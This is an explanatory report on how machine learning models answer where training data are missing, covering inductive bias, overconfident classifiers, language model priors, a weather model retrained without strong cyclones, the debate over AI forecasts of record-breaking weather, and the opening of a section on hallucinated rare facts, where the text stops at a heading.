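# How AI systems fill gaps in their training data with assumptions of their own

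## Why a model must assume something where it has no data

Machine learning is a way of making a program from examples. To make software that tells cats from dogs, a developer collects labelled photographs, called the training data, instead of writing down what a cat looks like. She then runs a procedure, called training, that adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs match the labels. The adjusted program is called a model. Weather forecasts, medical risk scores, image generators and chatbots now come from models of this kind.

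A trained model returns an output for any input in the right format, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. Its parameters define a rule that applies to all such inputs, just as the formula y = 2x applies to a million as well as to three. A *gap* is a region of possible inputs for which the training data hold few or no examples, or a single input that lacks the information needed for an answer. *Gap-filling* means giving a definite answer in a gap, where the answer depends on the model's assumptions because the evidence doesn't determine it. Most gaps are accidents of what people recorded, but researchers create some deliberately, for example by withholding strong cyclones from a weather model's training set to see what it then forecasts.

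### Why examples alone do not settle new cases

Training usually means making an average error as small as possible. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, give the standard formula:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(Xᵢ), Yᵢ)

Here f is a candidate rule, the n pairs (Xᵢ, Yᵢ) are the training examples, and ℓ is a penalty for the difference between the rule's answer and the recorded one. The formula uses only these n examples, so two rules that match every example both score zero, even if they disagree on every other input.

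A region without data contains no information, so any statistical guarantee about predictions there needs an extra assumption. Engelke and colleagues focus mostly on *extrapolation*, which is prediction for inputs outside the range that the training data cover. The *support* is the set of inputs or outputs that the training distribution can produce. An input unlike those in the training data is *out-of-distribution*.

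The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made the underlying logical point in 1980, in a technical report called *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Imagine a learner that keeps every yes/no rule consistent with the examples and prefers none of them. Take any new case. For each surviving rule that answers yes, there is a twin that agrees with it everywhere else and answers no. A vote among the rules therefore ties on every new case, and the learner can repeat the labels in its examples and do nothing more. Whatever breaks the tie has to come from outside the examples. The usual name for it is *inductive bias*: the assumptions by which a learning method prefers one rule over others that fit the training data equally well. ("Bias" in this sense is no fault. A learner without it learns nothing.)

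No tie-breaker is better than the others when averaged over every way the unseen cases could turn out. If three yes/no cases remain unseen, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities. Guessing "yes" for all three gets three right in one possibility, two right in three, one right in three, and none right in the last. That makes 12 correct answers over 8 possibilities, or 1.5 on average. Every other fixed guess also averages 1.5, as does flipping a coin for each case.

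Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the general version, one of the results now known as the no-free-lunch theorems. Every learning algorithm has the same expected error on cases outside its training set when that error is averaged evenly over all possible truths, at least if the score only counts right and wrong answers. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate this with a person who predicts, on three successive mornings, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. She may use the earlier mornings however she likes, which gives 128 possible strategies. There are eight possible histories, and each strategy is right every day in exactly one of them and wrong every day in exactly one other.

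Critics object to the averaging because it treats all eight histories as equally likely, so the known mornings carry no information about the next one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the even average as a mathematical tool that should not be read as a picture of the world. He says that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it is used on. He also warns that knowing the world favours some problems over others is not enough to choose an algorithm.

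*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (Goldblum and colleagues, 2023) argues that present-day neural networks are rather well matched to the problems people give them. The paper uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. Almost all possible sequences have no description much shorter than themselves, but such sequences rarely occur in practice. Real problems have structure that a learner can exploit by preferring simple answers.

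This is a good explanation of why machine learning works as often as it does, but a model still needs assumptions, as two recent philosophical papers argue. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) observes that every predictor corresponds to some measure of description length, and so can count as preferring "simple" answers under some definition of simple. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats the simplicity preference of modern networks as a substantive assumption about which models are good, which depends partly on the language used to measure simplicity. This matters a great deal where there is no data, because several answers there can each be simple.

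### Four points and a question about x = 6

Four standard methods can each fit the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) exactly. A decision tree sorts inputs into bins using a chain of thresholds and gives every input in a bin the same output. A piecewise-linear fit joins neighbouring points with straight lines. A quadratic is a curve of the form ax² + bx + c. A Gaussian process assigns probabilities to whole curves, assuming that nearby inputs have similar outputs. The version below starts from an average of zero, and its similarity between points fades over a distance of about 1.

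| Method | Answer at x = 2.6 | Answer at x = 6 | What it assumes beyond the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 9 | 9 | The last value persists |
| Piecewise-linear fit | 7 | 24 | The last slope persists |
| Quadratic | 6.76 | 36 | One curve holds everywhere |
| Zero-mean Gaussian process | about 7.5 | about 0.1 | Distant points carry no information |

Between the points, the four predictions range from 6.76 to 9. At x = 6 they range from almost 0 to 36, and training error can't be used to choose among them because it is zero for all four. Other curves fit the data equally well. For any c, the curve x² + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) passes through every point, and at x = 6 it equals 36 + 360c, so c can be chosen to give any prediction there.

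Most readers will feel that 36 is the right answer, and a routine check supports them. If we hold out the last point and refit, the quadratic correctly predicts 9 at x = 3, while the straight line gives 7 and the tree gives 4. But this only shows that the curve held between 2 and 3. Suppose the points record how far a stone has fallen, in suitable units, at successive moments. The square law is then correct until the stone lands. If the ground is 9 units down, the tree is right at x = 6 and the quadratic is off by 27. Choosing between them requires knowledge about stones and the ground that the four points don't contain.

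If the stone is still falling, the Gaussian process makes the worst prediction of the four, but it is the only one that comes with an error bar. Midway between x = 1 and x = 2, the bar is about a tenth as wide as it was before the model had any data. At x = 6, it is back to more than 99.9% of that width. The other three models give no indication that a prediction is far from the data. But the error bar also depends on an assumption, because a person chose the distance over which similarity fades.

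Another option is to choose a weak assumption and state it openly. Engelke and colleagues recommend extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for events such as record floods. Its central result is that, for a large majority of well-known distributions, the part above a high threshold approximately follows one family of curves, with one number for the scale and one for how heavy the tail is. A statistician estimates both numbers from moderately large observations and extends the curve to sizes nobody has recorded, though the extension can still be wrong.

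With a neural network this is much harder to see. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, looked at networks made of piecewise-linear units, the kind that can only draw straight segments and bends, and trained small ones to reproduce x². As the number of training points rose from 5 to 150, the error inside the data range fell from 0.399 to 0.052. The number of bends in use barely changed, from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly improved where the bends sat. Past the last bend the network still runs straight for ever, however many points it had to learn from. (The bends of a trained network need not fall on the data points, so 24 is the answer of one tidy piecewise-linear fit, and a real network would continue along some other straight line.)

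A formula that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos published in 2020 helps explain why a model always produces an answer. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends it to the kinds of training that people use in practice, at least for networks with smooth units. According to the formula, a trained network's output for a new input equals its output before training plus a sum over all the training examples. Each example contributes according to how wrong the network was about it during training, multiplied by how similar the new input is to it. Two inputs count as similar if adjusting the network's parameters to change the output for one also changes the output for the other, so two pictures that look nothing alike can be similar. The formula has no special case for an input that resembles none of the examples, so the sum still produces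 a number.

### Confidence far from the data

A wrong answer at x = 6 would do less harm if it came with low confidence, but the mathematics of a common type of classifier tends to produce high confidence far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks whose units, called ReLUs, pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and applies one linear formula in each.

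A finite number of regions cannot cover an infinite space unless some of them extend for ever. Move away from the origin in a straight line, and sooner or later the path enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the score for each class changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have exactly the same rate, the leading one pulls further and further ahead. The network then converts scores into confidence with the softmax function, which for two classes depends only on the difference d between the scores:

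confidence = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

A score difference of 2 gives 88% confidence, and a difference of 10 gives more than 99.99%. If the difference grows by 2 with every unit of distance, the classifier's confidence rises from 88% at one unit out to more than 99.99% at five, in a region where it has no examples. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, only moves this farther out. If the constant is ten, the classifier reaches the same confidence at fifty units instead of five.

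The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so it does not apply directly to photographs, though Hein and colleagues did find high-confidence mistakes on images by experiment. The theorem also does not hold in any outer region where two classes share exactly the same slope, which is unlikely in an ordinary trained network. The behaviour comes from the network's design, and other classifiers can avoid it. In a radial basis function network, each unit responds only near a training example, so all the scores fade to zero far from the training data and the confidence falls back to an even split, 50% each for two classes.

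Hein and colleagues also tried a remedy that kept the ReLU design. They filled part of the gap in the training data with noise images and penalised the network for being confident about them. This lowered its confidence on noise and also on unrelated kinds of picture.

Calibration, the usual check on a model's confidence, does not detect this problem. A model is *calibrated* if the claims it makes with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. People measure this on test cases that normally come from the same source as the training data, so a classifier can score perfectly and still be certain and wrong at five units out.

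Distance from the data works as a warning sign only up to a point. Rocha and colleagues tested this on a ripple-like function for which they could work out which faraway questions the training data already settled, given the right type of rule. The data settled 56.3% of them. Groups of separately trained networks, whose disagreement is supposed to reveal uncertainty, gave confident wrong answers to those questions, while methods that measure distance marked the same questions as the most doubtful. Someone who knows that the stone is still falling freely can answer as easily at x = 6 as at x = 2, so a wide error bar at x = 6 reflects the Gaussian process's assumption about distance as much as real ignorance.

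### Language models with nothing to go on

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns from an enormous amount of text and has no explicit setting for how curves should continue. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) tested what such models assume anyway. They described an unknown function, listed a few (x, y) pairs from it, and asked for the value at a new x. They put each new x in a separate prompt and required the model to reply with only a number. They then plotted all the replies together.

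Lei and Cooper also left the pairs out entirely. The replies of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to unconnected prompts still formed structured patterns instead of scattering, even though no answer is better than any other without observations. The patterns differed between the two models. Across their experiments, Lei and Cooper mention straight lines and steady rises or falls as typical shapes. They call these patterns beliefs, but they use the word only for the predictions and make no claim about anything inside the model. The no-observation plots cover only those two models, both from 2024, so they demonstrate that the effect exists but give little evidence of how strong it is in current systems.

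This is called a *prior*, meaning what a model treats as likely before it sees the evidence in a particular input. The prior stays visible even when there is some evidence. In another experiment, GPT-4o received two points and was told that the curve was either bell-shaped or S-shaped. Over 50 repetitions, its answers kept forming smooth curves. The bell curves rarely went above about 1, and the two given points were often on opposite sides of the peak, although the points implied neither of these things.

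A prior can be useful. Lei and Cooper had GPT-4o search for the best value of the Branin function, a textbook test problem, without naming it. GPT-4o did better than a Gaussian process on the standard version, but the advantage disappeared when they kept the function's general shape and moved the best values elsewhere.

Under a neutral prompt, the models' uncertainty was weakly or even negatively related to how much the observations left open. Telling the models in one added sentence that many functions could still fit the points improved the match when each x had its own prompt. Asking a model directly about its assumption is less reliable. In some trials, the model's numerical answers formed a clear rising line, but it chose "unclear" when asked to name the trend. These results are for quick numerical answers without written-out reasoning, and models that reason at length first might do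 better.

### Data bias, gaps and missing information

A model can give a wrong or skewed answer for three different reasons, and the four points are enough to show each. People often blame "biased data", and sometimes they are right.

Suppose somebody miscopied the last point as (3, 12). Any method that fits the data well will predict 12 at x = 3, and more records from the same careless copyist will not help. This is *data bias*, a skew or error in the training data that a model would reproduce if it copied the data faithfully. The question about x = 6 is instead a gap in the training data. The points may all be correct, but none of them is near x = 6. Now suppose that the value of x in the question is smudged. Even if the training data covers every possible x, this input does not determine an answer. A model that has to give one number, and is penalized least for staying close to all the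 possibilities, will give 3.5, the average of 0, 1, 4 and 9, although no example has that value. Correcting the records fixes the miscopied point. The gap at x = 6 needs new observations or a defensible assumption, and the smudge needs a cleaner input or a refusal to answer.

Real cases are seldom so clear-cut, so this report applies its own rule of thumb, not an established method, to the cases that follow. If a perfectly faithful copy of the data would show the same error, the error is data bias. If other models that fit the data equally well would have answered differently, the model's assumptions decided the answer. When several rules fit the data equally well but disagree elsewhere, the condition is called *underspecification*. It can affect the goals a system picks up in training as well as its predictions.

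A bias in a model's output can come partly from the data and partly from the model. Suppose women appear in 70% of the kitchen photographs in a model's training data, but in 85% of the kitchens the model draws. A model that copied the data faithfully would draw women in 70% of kitchens. The model adds the other 15 percentage points, an effect called bias amplification.

Agreement among models in this test does not prove that the data determined their answer, because the models may share an assumption. A hundred piecewise-linear networks, for example, will all continue in straight lines beyond the data. The confidently wrong groups of networks that Rocha and colleagues describe are probably another case of this. Comparing different kinds of method is therefore better than rerunning one. Hardly anyone can afford to train a second large language model to see whether it answers differently, so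 the evidence for those systems is mostly indirect.

Priors learned from data are harder to classify. Textbooks and websites contain many straight lines, and GPT-4o's preference for orderly curves plausibly comes from there, in which case a model that faithfully copied the text would have the same preference. But the text contained no facts about the function that Lei and Cooper had in mind. It seems that the preference came from the data, and that the model gave a definite number even though the input lacked the information to determine it.

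*Hallucination*, the word most people use for a chatbot's inventions, can apply to output in more than one of these categories. It means plausible output that is false or has no basis in the input or the training data. A chatbot that repeats a wrong date from a web page is hallucinating in this broad sense, though it copied an error rather than filling a gap. The quadratic's prediction of 36 does fill a gap, and it is correct if the stone is still falling.

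## A weather model trained without strong cyclones

It is usually harder to tell what is missing from decades of global weather data than it was with the four points, unless researchers create the gap themselves. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They removed the strong tropical cyclones from the training data of an AI weather model called FourCastNet, retrained it from scratch and used it to forecast some of the strongest storms of recent years. The forecasts could then be checked against what those storms actually did.

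A "gray swan" is a weather event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. Climate change makes some gray swans more likely, just as forecasters are beginning to rely on models trained only on past weather. The experiment tested whether such a model could still forecast a gray swan by applying the relationships it had learned from weak storms to strong ones.

### FourCastNet and its five training sets

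A conventional forecast comes from a computer that solves the equations for the motion of air. FourCastNet contains no such equations. It is a neural network that takes the state of the global atmosphere at one moment, described by 20 variables on a grid, and returns the state six hours later:

x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ)

Here x is the state of the atmosphere, M is the network, and θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. A five-day forecast takes 20 such steps, each starting from the previous step's output. The training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Sun and colleagues trained on the years 1979 to 2015 and tested on 2018 to 2023.

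The lower the pressure at the centre of a cyclone, the stronger the storm. Ordinary sea-level pressure is about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa), and Sun and colleagues drew their line at 988 hPa. On the usual hurricane scale from 1 to 5, the median Category 3 storm in ERA5 has a pressure of 987 hPa, so the cut removed roughly Categories 3 to 5. They prepared five training sets:

| Training set | What the researchers removed |
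|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| noTC | Every snapshot with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, about 25% of the data |
| Rand | A random 25% of the data, sparing every snapshot with a Category 3–5 cyclone |
| noWP | Snapshots with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific, which account for about half of the noTC cut |
| noNA | Snapshots with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic, about 9% of the noTC cut |

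Rand is a control. If noTC did badly merely because it had a quarter less data, Rand would do badly too.

For each training set, the team trained five models from different random starting values, 25 in all. Each model took about a week to train on four high-end graphics processors. The team couldn't save time by adapting an existing FourCastNet model, because it would already have learned from the storms they wanted to withhold.

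The test storms were the 20 cyclones of 2018–2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, the study's definition of Category 5. More storms actually reached Category 5, but the researchers used only ERA5 data for training and testing. Nobody knows the exact state of the atmosphere, so they started each forecast from 51 slightly different versions of it. They trained five models on each training set, which gives 255 forecasts of each storm per training set.

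### Hurricane Lee

The winds of Hurricane Lee, a Category 5 storm in 2023, increased by 85 miles per hour (140 km/h) within 24 hours. The Full and Rand models forecast this rapid strengthening fairly well, though about a day late, and almost all of their 255 forecasts predicted pressures below 970 hPa.

In all 255 noTC forecasts, the storm weakened at first. It then slowly regained strength, but its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. Lee's pressure in ERA5 was about 960 hPa, according to a later article in *SIAM News* by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues. Anyone relying on the noTC forecasts would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm. FourCastNet does not attach a probability to its output, so only disagreement among the forecasts could have indicated uncertainty, and all of them showed the initial weakening.

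The results for the other storms were similar. When the forecasts started a day before a storm crossed 988 hPa, the noTC models predicted its strengthening with some success for the first day. Then the strengthening slowed dramatically, and the pressure barely got below 980 hPa. When the forecasts started a day after the crossing, so that the input was out-of-distribution, the noTC models weakened the storm towards the pressures in their training data. A few individual forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

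This forecast is more like the decision tree's prediction at x = 6, which repeated the largest value in its data, than the quadratic's. The weak storms in the noTC data did not determine this result, because the equations in a physics-based model also fit weak storms and have no boundary at 988 hPa. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, the AI model's own assumptions decided much of the forecast.

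Part of the slowdown near 988 hPa may come from bias that the cut introduced into the data. FourCastNet's last stage of training compares its forecasts with the next two snapshots, which cover 12 hours. To keep strong storms out of those comparisons, Sun and colleagues also had to drop the two snapshots before each one with a storm below 988 hPa. Among storms at, say, 990 hPa, the noTC data therefore kept only those that did not cross 988 hPa in the following 12 hours. A model that reproduced these data accurately would also stop most storms near 988 hPa. The forecasts that began below 988 hPa are clearer evidence of gap-filling, because the noTC data contained no tropical storms of that strength, whether strengthening or weakening.

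The usual tests of a weather model would have missed all this. The noTC models matched the Full models on global weather, tropical weather and Category 1–2 cyclones. They also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well, since a cyclone's path depends largely on surrounding winds that are not rare. Rand performed about as well as Full on the strong storms, which rules out the smaller amount of data as the cause, but both consistently forecast storms that were somewhat too weak.

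### Why Atlantic storms helped and mid-latitude storms did not

The noTC data contained many pressures below 988 hPa, because deep lows are common in the middle latitudes and the researchers removed snapshots based only on what happened in the tropics. If the models had only needed examples of low pressure, the mid-latitude storms should have provided them.

But tropical cyclones get their energy from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, while mid-latitude storms get theirs from the contrast between warm and cold air. Their wind patterns also differ, with a tropical cyclone's strongest winds near its centre. When Sun and colleagues plotted pressure against wind speed, they found that tropical winds were markedly stronger at lower pressures once the pressure fell below 1,000 hPa. The relationship was much looser in the middle latitudes, where very low pressure with light wind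 was not unusual. FourCastNet takes in the whole state of the atmosphere, so a deep mid-latitude low is a poor example of a deep tropical one for the network, even if both have a pressure of 970 hPa.

A model can learn to forecast strong cyclones in one tropical ocean from examples in another. The noWP and noNA models forecast strengthening for every Category 5 storm tested in the ocean that their training data lacked, whether the forecast began before or after the 988 hPa crossing. Many of the forecast pressures fell well below 970 hPa. The noWP model did about as well as Full on 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms. It did worse on the rest, possibly because its training data had fewer intense storms overall.

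Sun and colleagues found this surprising, because FourCastNet's inputs implicitly contain the location. A network could fit the noWP data perfectly with the rule that intense cyclones happen everywhere in the tropics except the Western Pacific, or with a rule that ignores which ocean a storm is in. The trained networks behaved more as if they had learned the second, more general rule. The inductive bias of the same design therefore filled this gap fairly well and the noTC gap badly.

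Researchers who studied the extreme rain that fell on Dubai in 2024 call this kind of success *translocation*, in which a model reuses events it learned in another region. In their 2025 work, they distinguish it from extrapolation, in which a model goes from weaker events to stronger ones. The Dubai rain was unprecedented there, yet the AI model GraphCast predicted it well. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) mentions the case as a sign that models may handle a new event if it resembles past extremes elsewhere. The case is weaker evidence than the noWP and noNA models provide, because it involves a single storm and no retraining. The distinction is still useful, because a model can correctly forecast something that has never happened in a place without going beyond anything in its training data.

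It would be natural to suppose that the Full models succeeded because they had learned the physics of cyclones and the noTC models had not. Sun and colleagues checked one piece of that physics. Above the lowest layer of air, the forces in a tropical cyclone nearly cancel out, a condition called gradient-wind balance:

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f · V

The left side is the inward pull of the low pressure, where g is gravity, Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, and r is the distance from the storm's centre. The right side contains the centrifugal effect of wind blowing in a circle at speed V and the Coriolis effect of the Earth's rotation, whose strength at a given latitude is f. The storms in ERA5 satisfy the equation. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts of Full and noTC do not, and Full's are no closer to satisfying it than noTC's.

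Full therefore forecast Category 5 storms even though its forecasts did not follow a basic law that governs them. Sun and colleagues conclude that noTC failed mainly because it lacked comparable examples, and that building the balance into training might not have fixed this. Giving rare events extra weight, a common remedy for unbalanced data, would not have helped either, because the training data had no such examples to weight. They are more hopeful about running physics-based models until extreme storms appear, then adding those storms to the training data.

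### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Because retraining takes so much computing, Sun and colleagues tested only one model on one kind of weather, and they say that extending their findings to other models and other extremes is speculative. Zhang and colleagues tested several leading models on far more events, without retraining any of them. They define a record as a value at one ERA5 grid point that is more extreme than any at that point in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records on land outside Antarctica. Neighbouring points count separately, so one heatwave can produce a great many records.

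Zhang and colleagues compare the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Across all weather, the AI models mostly had smaller errors. For record-breaking weather, HRES did better at almost every forecast length, especially at short range. The AI models forecast temperatures that were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and they predicted too few records overall. Their errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues liken this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data, which seems much like noTC and its 988 hPa.

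Two preprints from October 2026 dispute that reading: *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues) and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues). Both point out that the AI models in Zhang and colleagues' study give a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error. The forecast that minimises expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, given what the forecaster knows. Statisticians call this average the *conditional mean*, and the answer of 3.5 for the smudged x in the previous section was an example.

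Suppose that tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C, and that nobody could know more today. The conditional mean is 39 °C. Suppose the local record is also 39 °C. A model that always forecasts the conditional mean predicts no record, although half of such days set one. Those record days average 41 °C, so the forecast is on average 2 degrees too low. On days above 41 °C, it is 3 degrees too low. The errors grow with the size of the record, as they would if the model's forecasts were capped, even though these forecasts are based on the correct probabilities.

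Van Velthoven and colleagues give the general form. Let μ be the ideal mean forecast, Z the outcome and u a threshold. If outcomes on both sides of the threshold are possible, then

μ − E[Z | Z > u] < 0

where E[Z | Z > u] is the average of the outcomes above the threshold. Raising u can only leave this gap as it is or widen it.

HRES is a single physical simulation of one possible future, not an average, so it sometimes reaches an extreme and sometimes overshoots or misses. The same European centre also runs an ensemble, a set of 50 simulations that represents the range of possible outcomes. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES predicted higher temperatures than the ensemble's average for more than 80% of heat records in 2022, and its errors on those records were much smaller. Both forecasts come from physical equations, so a lack of physics can't explain why the average was too mild. I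 think this is the most persuasive part of the reply.

Zhang and colleagues had anticipated some of the problem. They repeated the test on cases where the forecasts, and not the observations, exceeded the record, and HRES still came out ahead of GraphCast. But the result also depends on which data count as the truth. Following common practice, they scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own starting states, a dataset called HRES-fc0. Van Velthoven and colleagues reran a similar comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, this time scoring all models against the same data. The table gives typical errors two days ahead, on records that ERA5 identifies:

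| Record and model | Error against ERA5 | Error against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C |
| Heat, HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C |
| Wind, GraphCast | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Wind, HRES | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |

Which model does better on heat depends on the reference data, even though the forecasts and events stay the same. HRES does better on wind with either reference. Van Velthoven and colleagues add that the AI models outperform HRES against ERA5 on wind records that both forecast, so the wind result also depends partly on the choice of cases.

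### Forecasts that give a range

A newer type of AI model produces its own ensemble and is rewarded in training for getting the whole range of outcomes right. Wessel and colleagues compared two of these models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with the European centre's physics-based ensemble, using heat records over land in 2022 and forecasts of up to five days. Depending on the forecast length, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. The physics-based ensemble also generally gave records too little probability. Three days ahead, records occurred about 1.5 times as often as it had forecast, while WeatherNext 2's probabilities were almost exactly right.

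Weather services usually correct the physics-based ensemble statistically before they use it. A simple correction of this kind cut the share of records it missed to 9–16%, which is as good as WeatherNext 2, but the corrected ensemble forecast too many records and still did worse on scores that penalise false alarms. The gap also shrinks when the forecasts are compared with thermometer readings. At 5,778 weather stations, 62–63% of records were higher than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, and 50–52% were higher than every forecast in the AI ensembles. Wessel and colleagues got mixed results when they scored the forecasts against ERA5.

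Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on the same year and also included cold and wind. Their main score covers every day, so a forecast loses points for false alarms as well as for missed records. Measured against ERA5, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble for heat records two days ahead and 34–41% better for cold records. Ten days ahead, the gains fell to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold.

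The AI ensembles did less well on wind. Two days ahead, three of the four improved on the physics-based ensemble by 16–19%, while GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, was 29% worse. For wind that beat the old record by a wide margin, two of those three had lost their advantage by day ten. One of them, WeatherNext 2, was by then forecasting such winds about five times as often as they occurred. Only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead throughout.

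For heat, the AI advantage grew as the margin over the old record increased. Much of this growth comes from days when no such record occurred, so it is weaker evidence against a cap than it seems. Two days ahead, the physics-based ensemble forecast the most extreme heat records about eight times as often as they occurred in ERA5, and the AI ensembles gained by raising fewer false alarms. That is a real skill, but a different one from predicting the records that do occur. In the 28 cases where such a record occurred, WeatherNext 2 was 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble.

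Part of the heat advantage may also come from comparing the physics-based ensemble's forecasts with records from ERA5. Van Velthoven and colleagues caution that the ensemble has a slightly different climate from ERA5, and that this alone could make it exceed ERA5's records too often. The difference would also help explain why Wessel and colleagues, who scored the same ensemble against HRES-fc0, found that it forecast too few heat records.

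### How far the averaging argument reaches

Averaging alone cannot explain the cyclone experiment. Full and noTC used the same code, settings and training objective, and differed only in their training data, so averaging affects both in the same way. It may well be part of why Full and Rand forecast storms somewhat too weak, but it doesn't explain why almost all of Full's forecasts for Lee went below 970 hPa while none of noTC's went below 980 hPa.

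Averaging and missing data can still combine to limit how low a pressure the model predicts. An average lies within the range of the values that go into it. If every tropical outcome in the training data is at least 988 hPa, a model that has learned the average of those outcomes needs some extrapolation to predict even 980 hPa. A model that learns the whole range of outcomes faces much the same limit, because the range in the noTC data also stops at 988 hPa. Its inductive bias would have to extend that range for it to predict lower pressures.

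The records in this dispute mostly don't test extrapolation. Zhang and colleagues, and both replies, define a record by the history of one place and month. In July 2022, 40 °C was new to the United Kingdom, but it is ordinary in many other parts of the world, and all these models train on global data. As Van Velthoven and colleagues note, a new local record may resemble conditions that the model has met elsewhere, and an atmospheric state can be unfamiliar without breaking any record. Success on local heat records is therefore compatible with both the noWP result and the noTC result, because it could come from translocation. For the same reason, a failure on local records is not necessarily a failure to extrapolate.

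Zhang and colleagues count records against 1979–2017, but the GraphCast version behind their 2020 forecasts had trained on data up to 2019. Some of its "records" may therefore be no more extreme than something in its last two years of training data. The team also tested an operational version of GraphCast whose final tuning used data from 2016 to 2021, which includes the 2020 test events, and HRES still beat it. This supports the reply, because a model can't be extrapolating when the event itself is in its training data. The muted forecasts of those events must have some other cause, and averaging is the obvious candidate.

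The same objection applies to Wessel and colleagues, who also count records against 1979–2017. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the WeatherNext 2 forecasts for 2022 come from a model trained through 2021. If a day in 2022 broke the 1979–2017 record but not one set in 2019, it was within the range of the model's training data, even for that location. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoid the problem by counting records against data through 2021.

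*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers and concluded that physics-based models still do better on record-breaking events, though the evidence is narrower than for ordinary extremes. The formal review excludes preprints, and therefore both replies. It does include a case that points to a shortage of examples. A long-range AI model forecast cold spells in Europe and Asia three to four weeks ahead, but had less success with an unusual circulation pattern that had few parallels in its training data. The question was still open among specialists in August 2026, when *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) listed unprecedented extremes among the known failures of AI weather models. Three members of that team had also worked on the cyclone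 experiment.

Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. They claim only that such limits do not currently make AI forecasts of record heat worse than those of the operational physics-based ensemble. They leave open whether AI models can forecast tropical cyclones or extreme rain beyond the historical record. Neither reply includes a model retrained without the extremes. The missing experiment is to train a probabilistic model like WeatherNext 2 on the noTC data and count how many of its forecasts for Hurricane Lee fall below 970 hPa.

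## Birthdays and other facts that appear once in the training text

A weather model could in principle learn something about strong cyclones from weak ones, because both obey the same physics. No such rule connects one person's birthday to another's, so memorising a million birthdays doesn't help someone guess the next.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when he was born. Since the answer changed each time, the training data probably did not determine it. But counting the facts that occur exactly once in the training data can give a fair idea of how often a model will invent such answers.

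### Arbitrary facts

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) call a fact *arbitrary* if nobody can work it out from other facts by a rule. Their example is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. The opposite is a *systematic* fact, such as 572 < 120,523. A model that has learned how numbers work can get this right without having seen the two numbers together.

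Some arbitrary facts are well known. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of Stephen King's novel *The Shining*, published in 1977. A model can't work out that year from a rule, but it can memorise it because many texts repeat it. The difficult facts are both arbitrary and rare, like a birthday that appears in a single obituary.

The theory is mainly about *base models*. A base model is a language model that has only gone through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the text in a huge collection. Developers then use further training, called post-training, to turn it into a chatbot. A base model can predict what other people will write, or it can write text itself. A phone that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is making a good prediction, but if the same system makes up a whole sentence about what somebody had for lunch,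 the sentence will almost certainly be false.

### Estimating what the text left out

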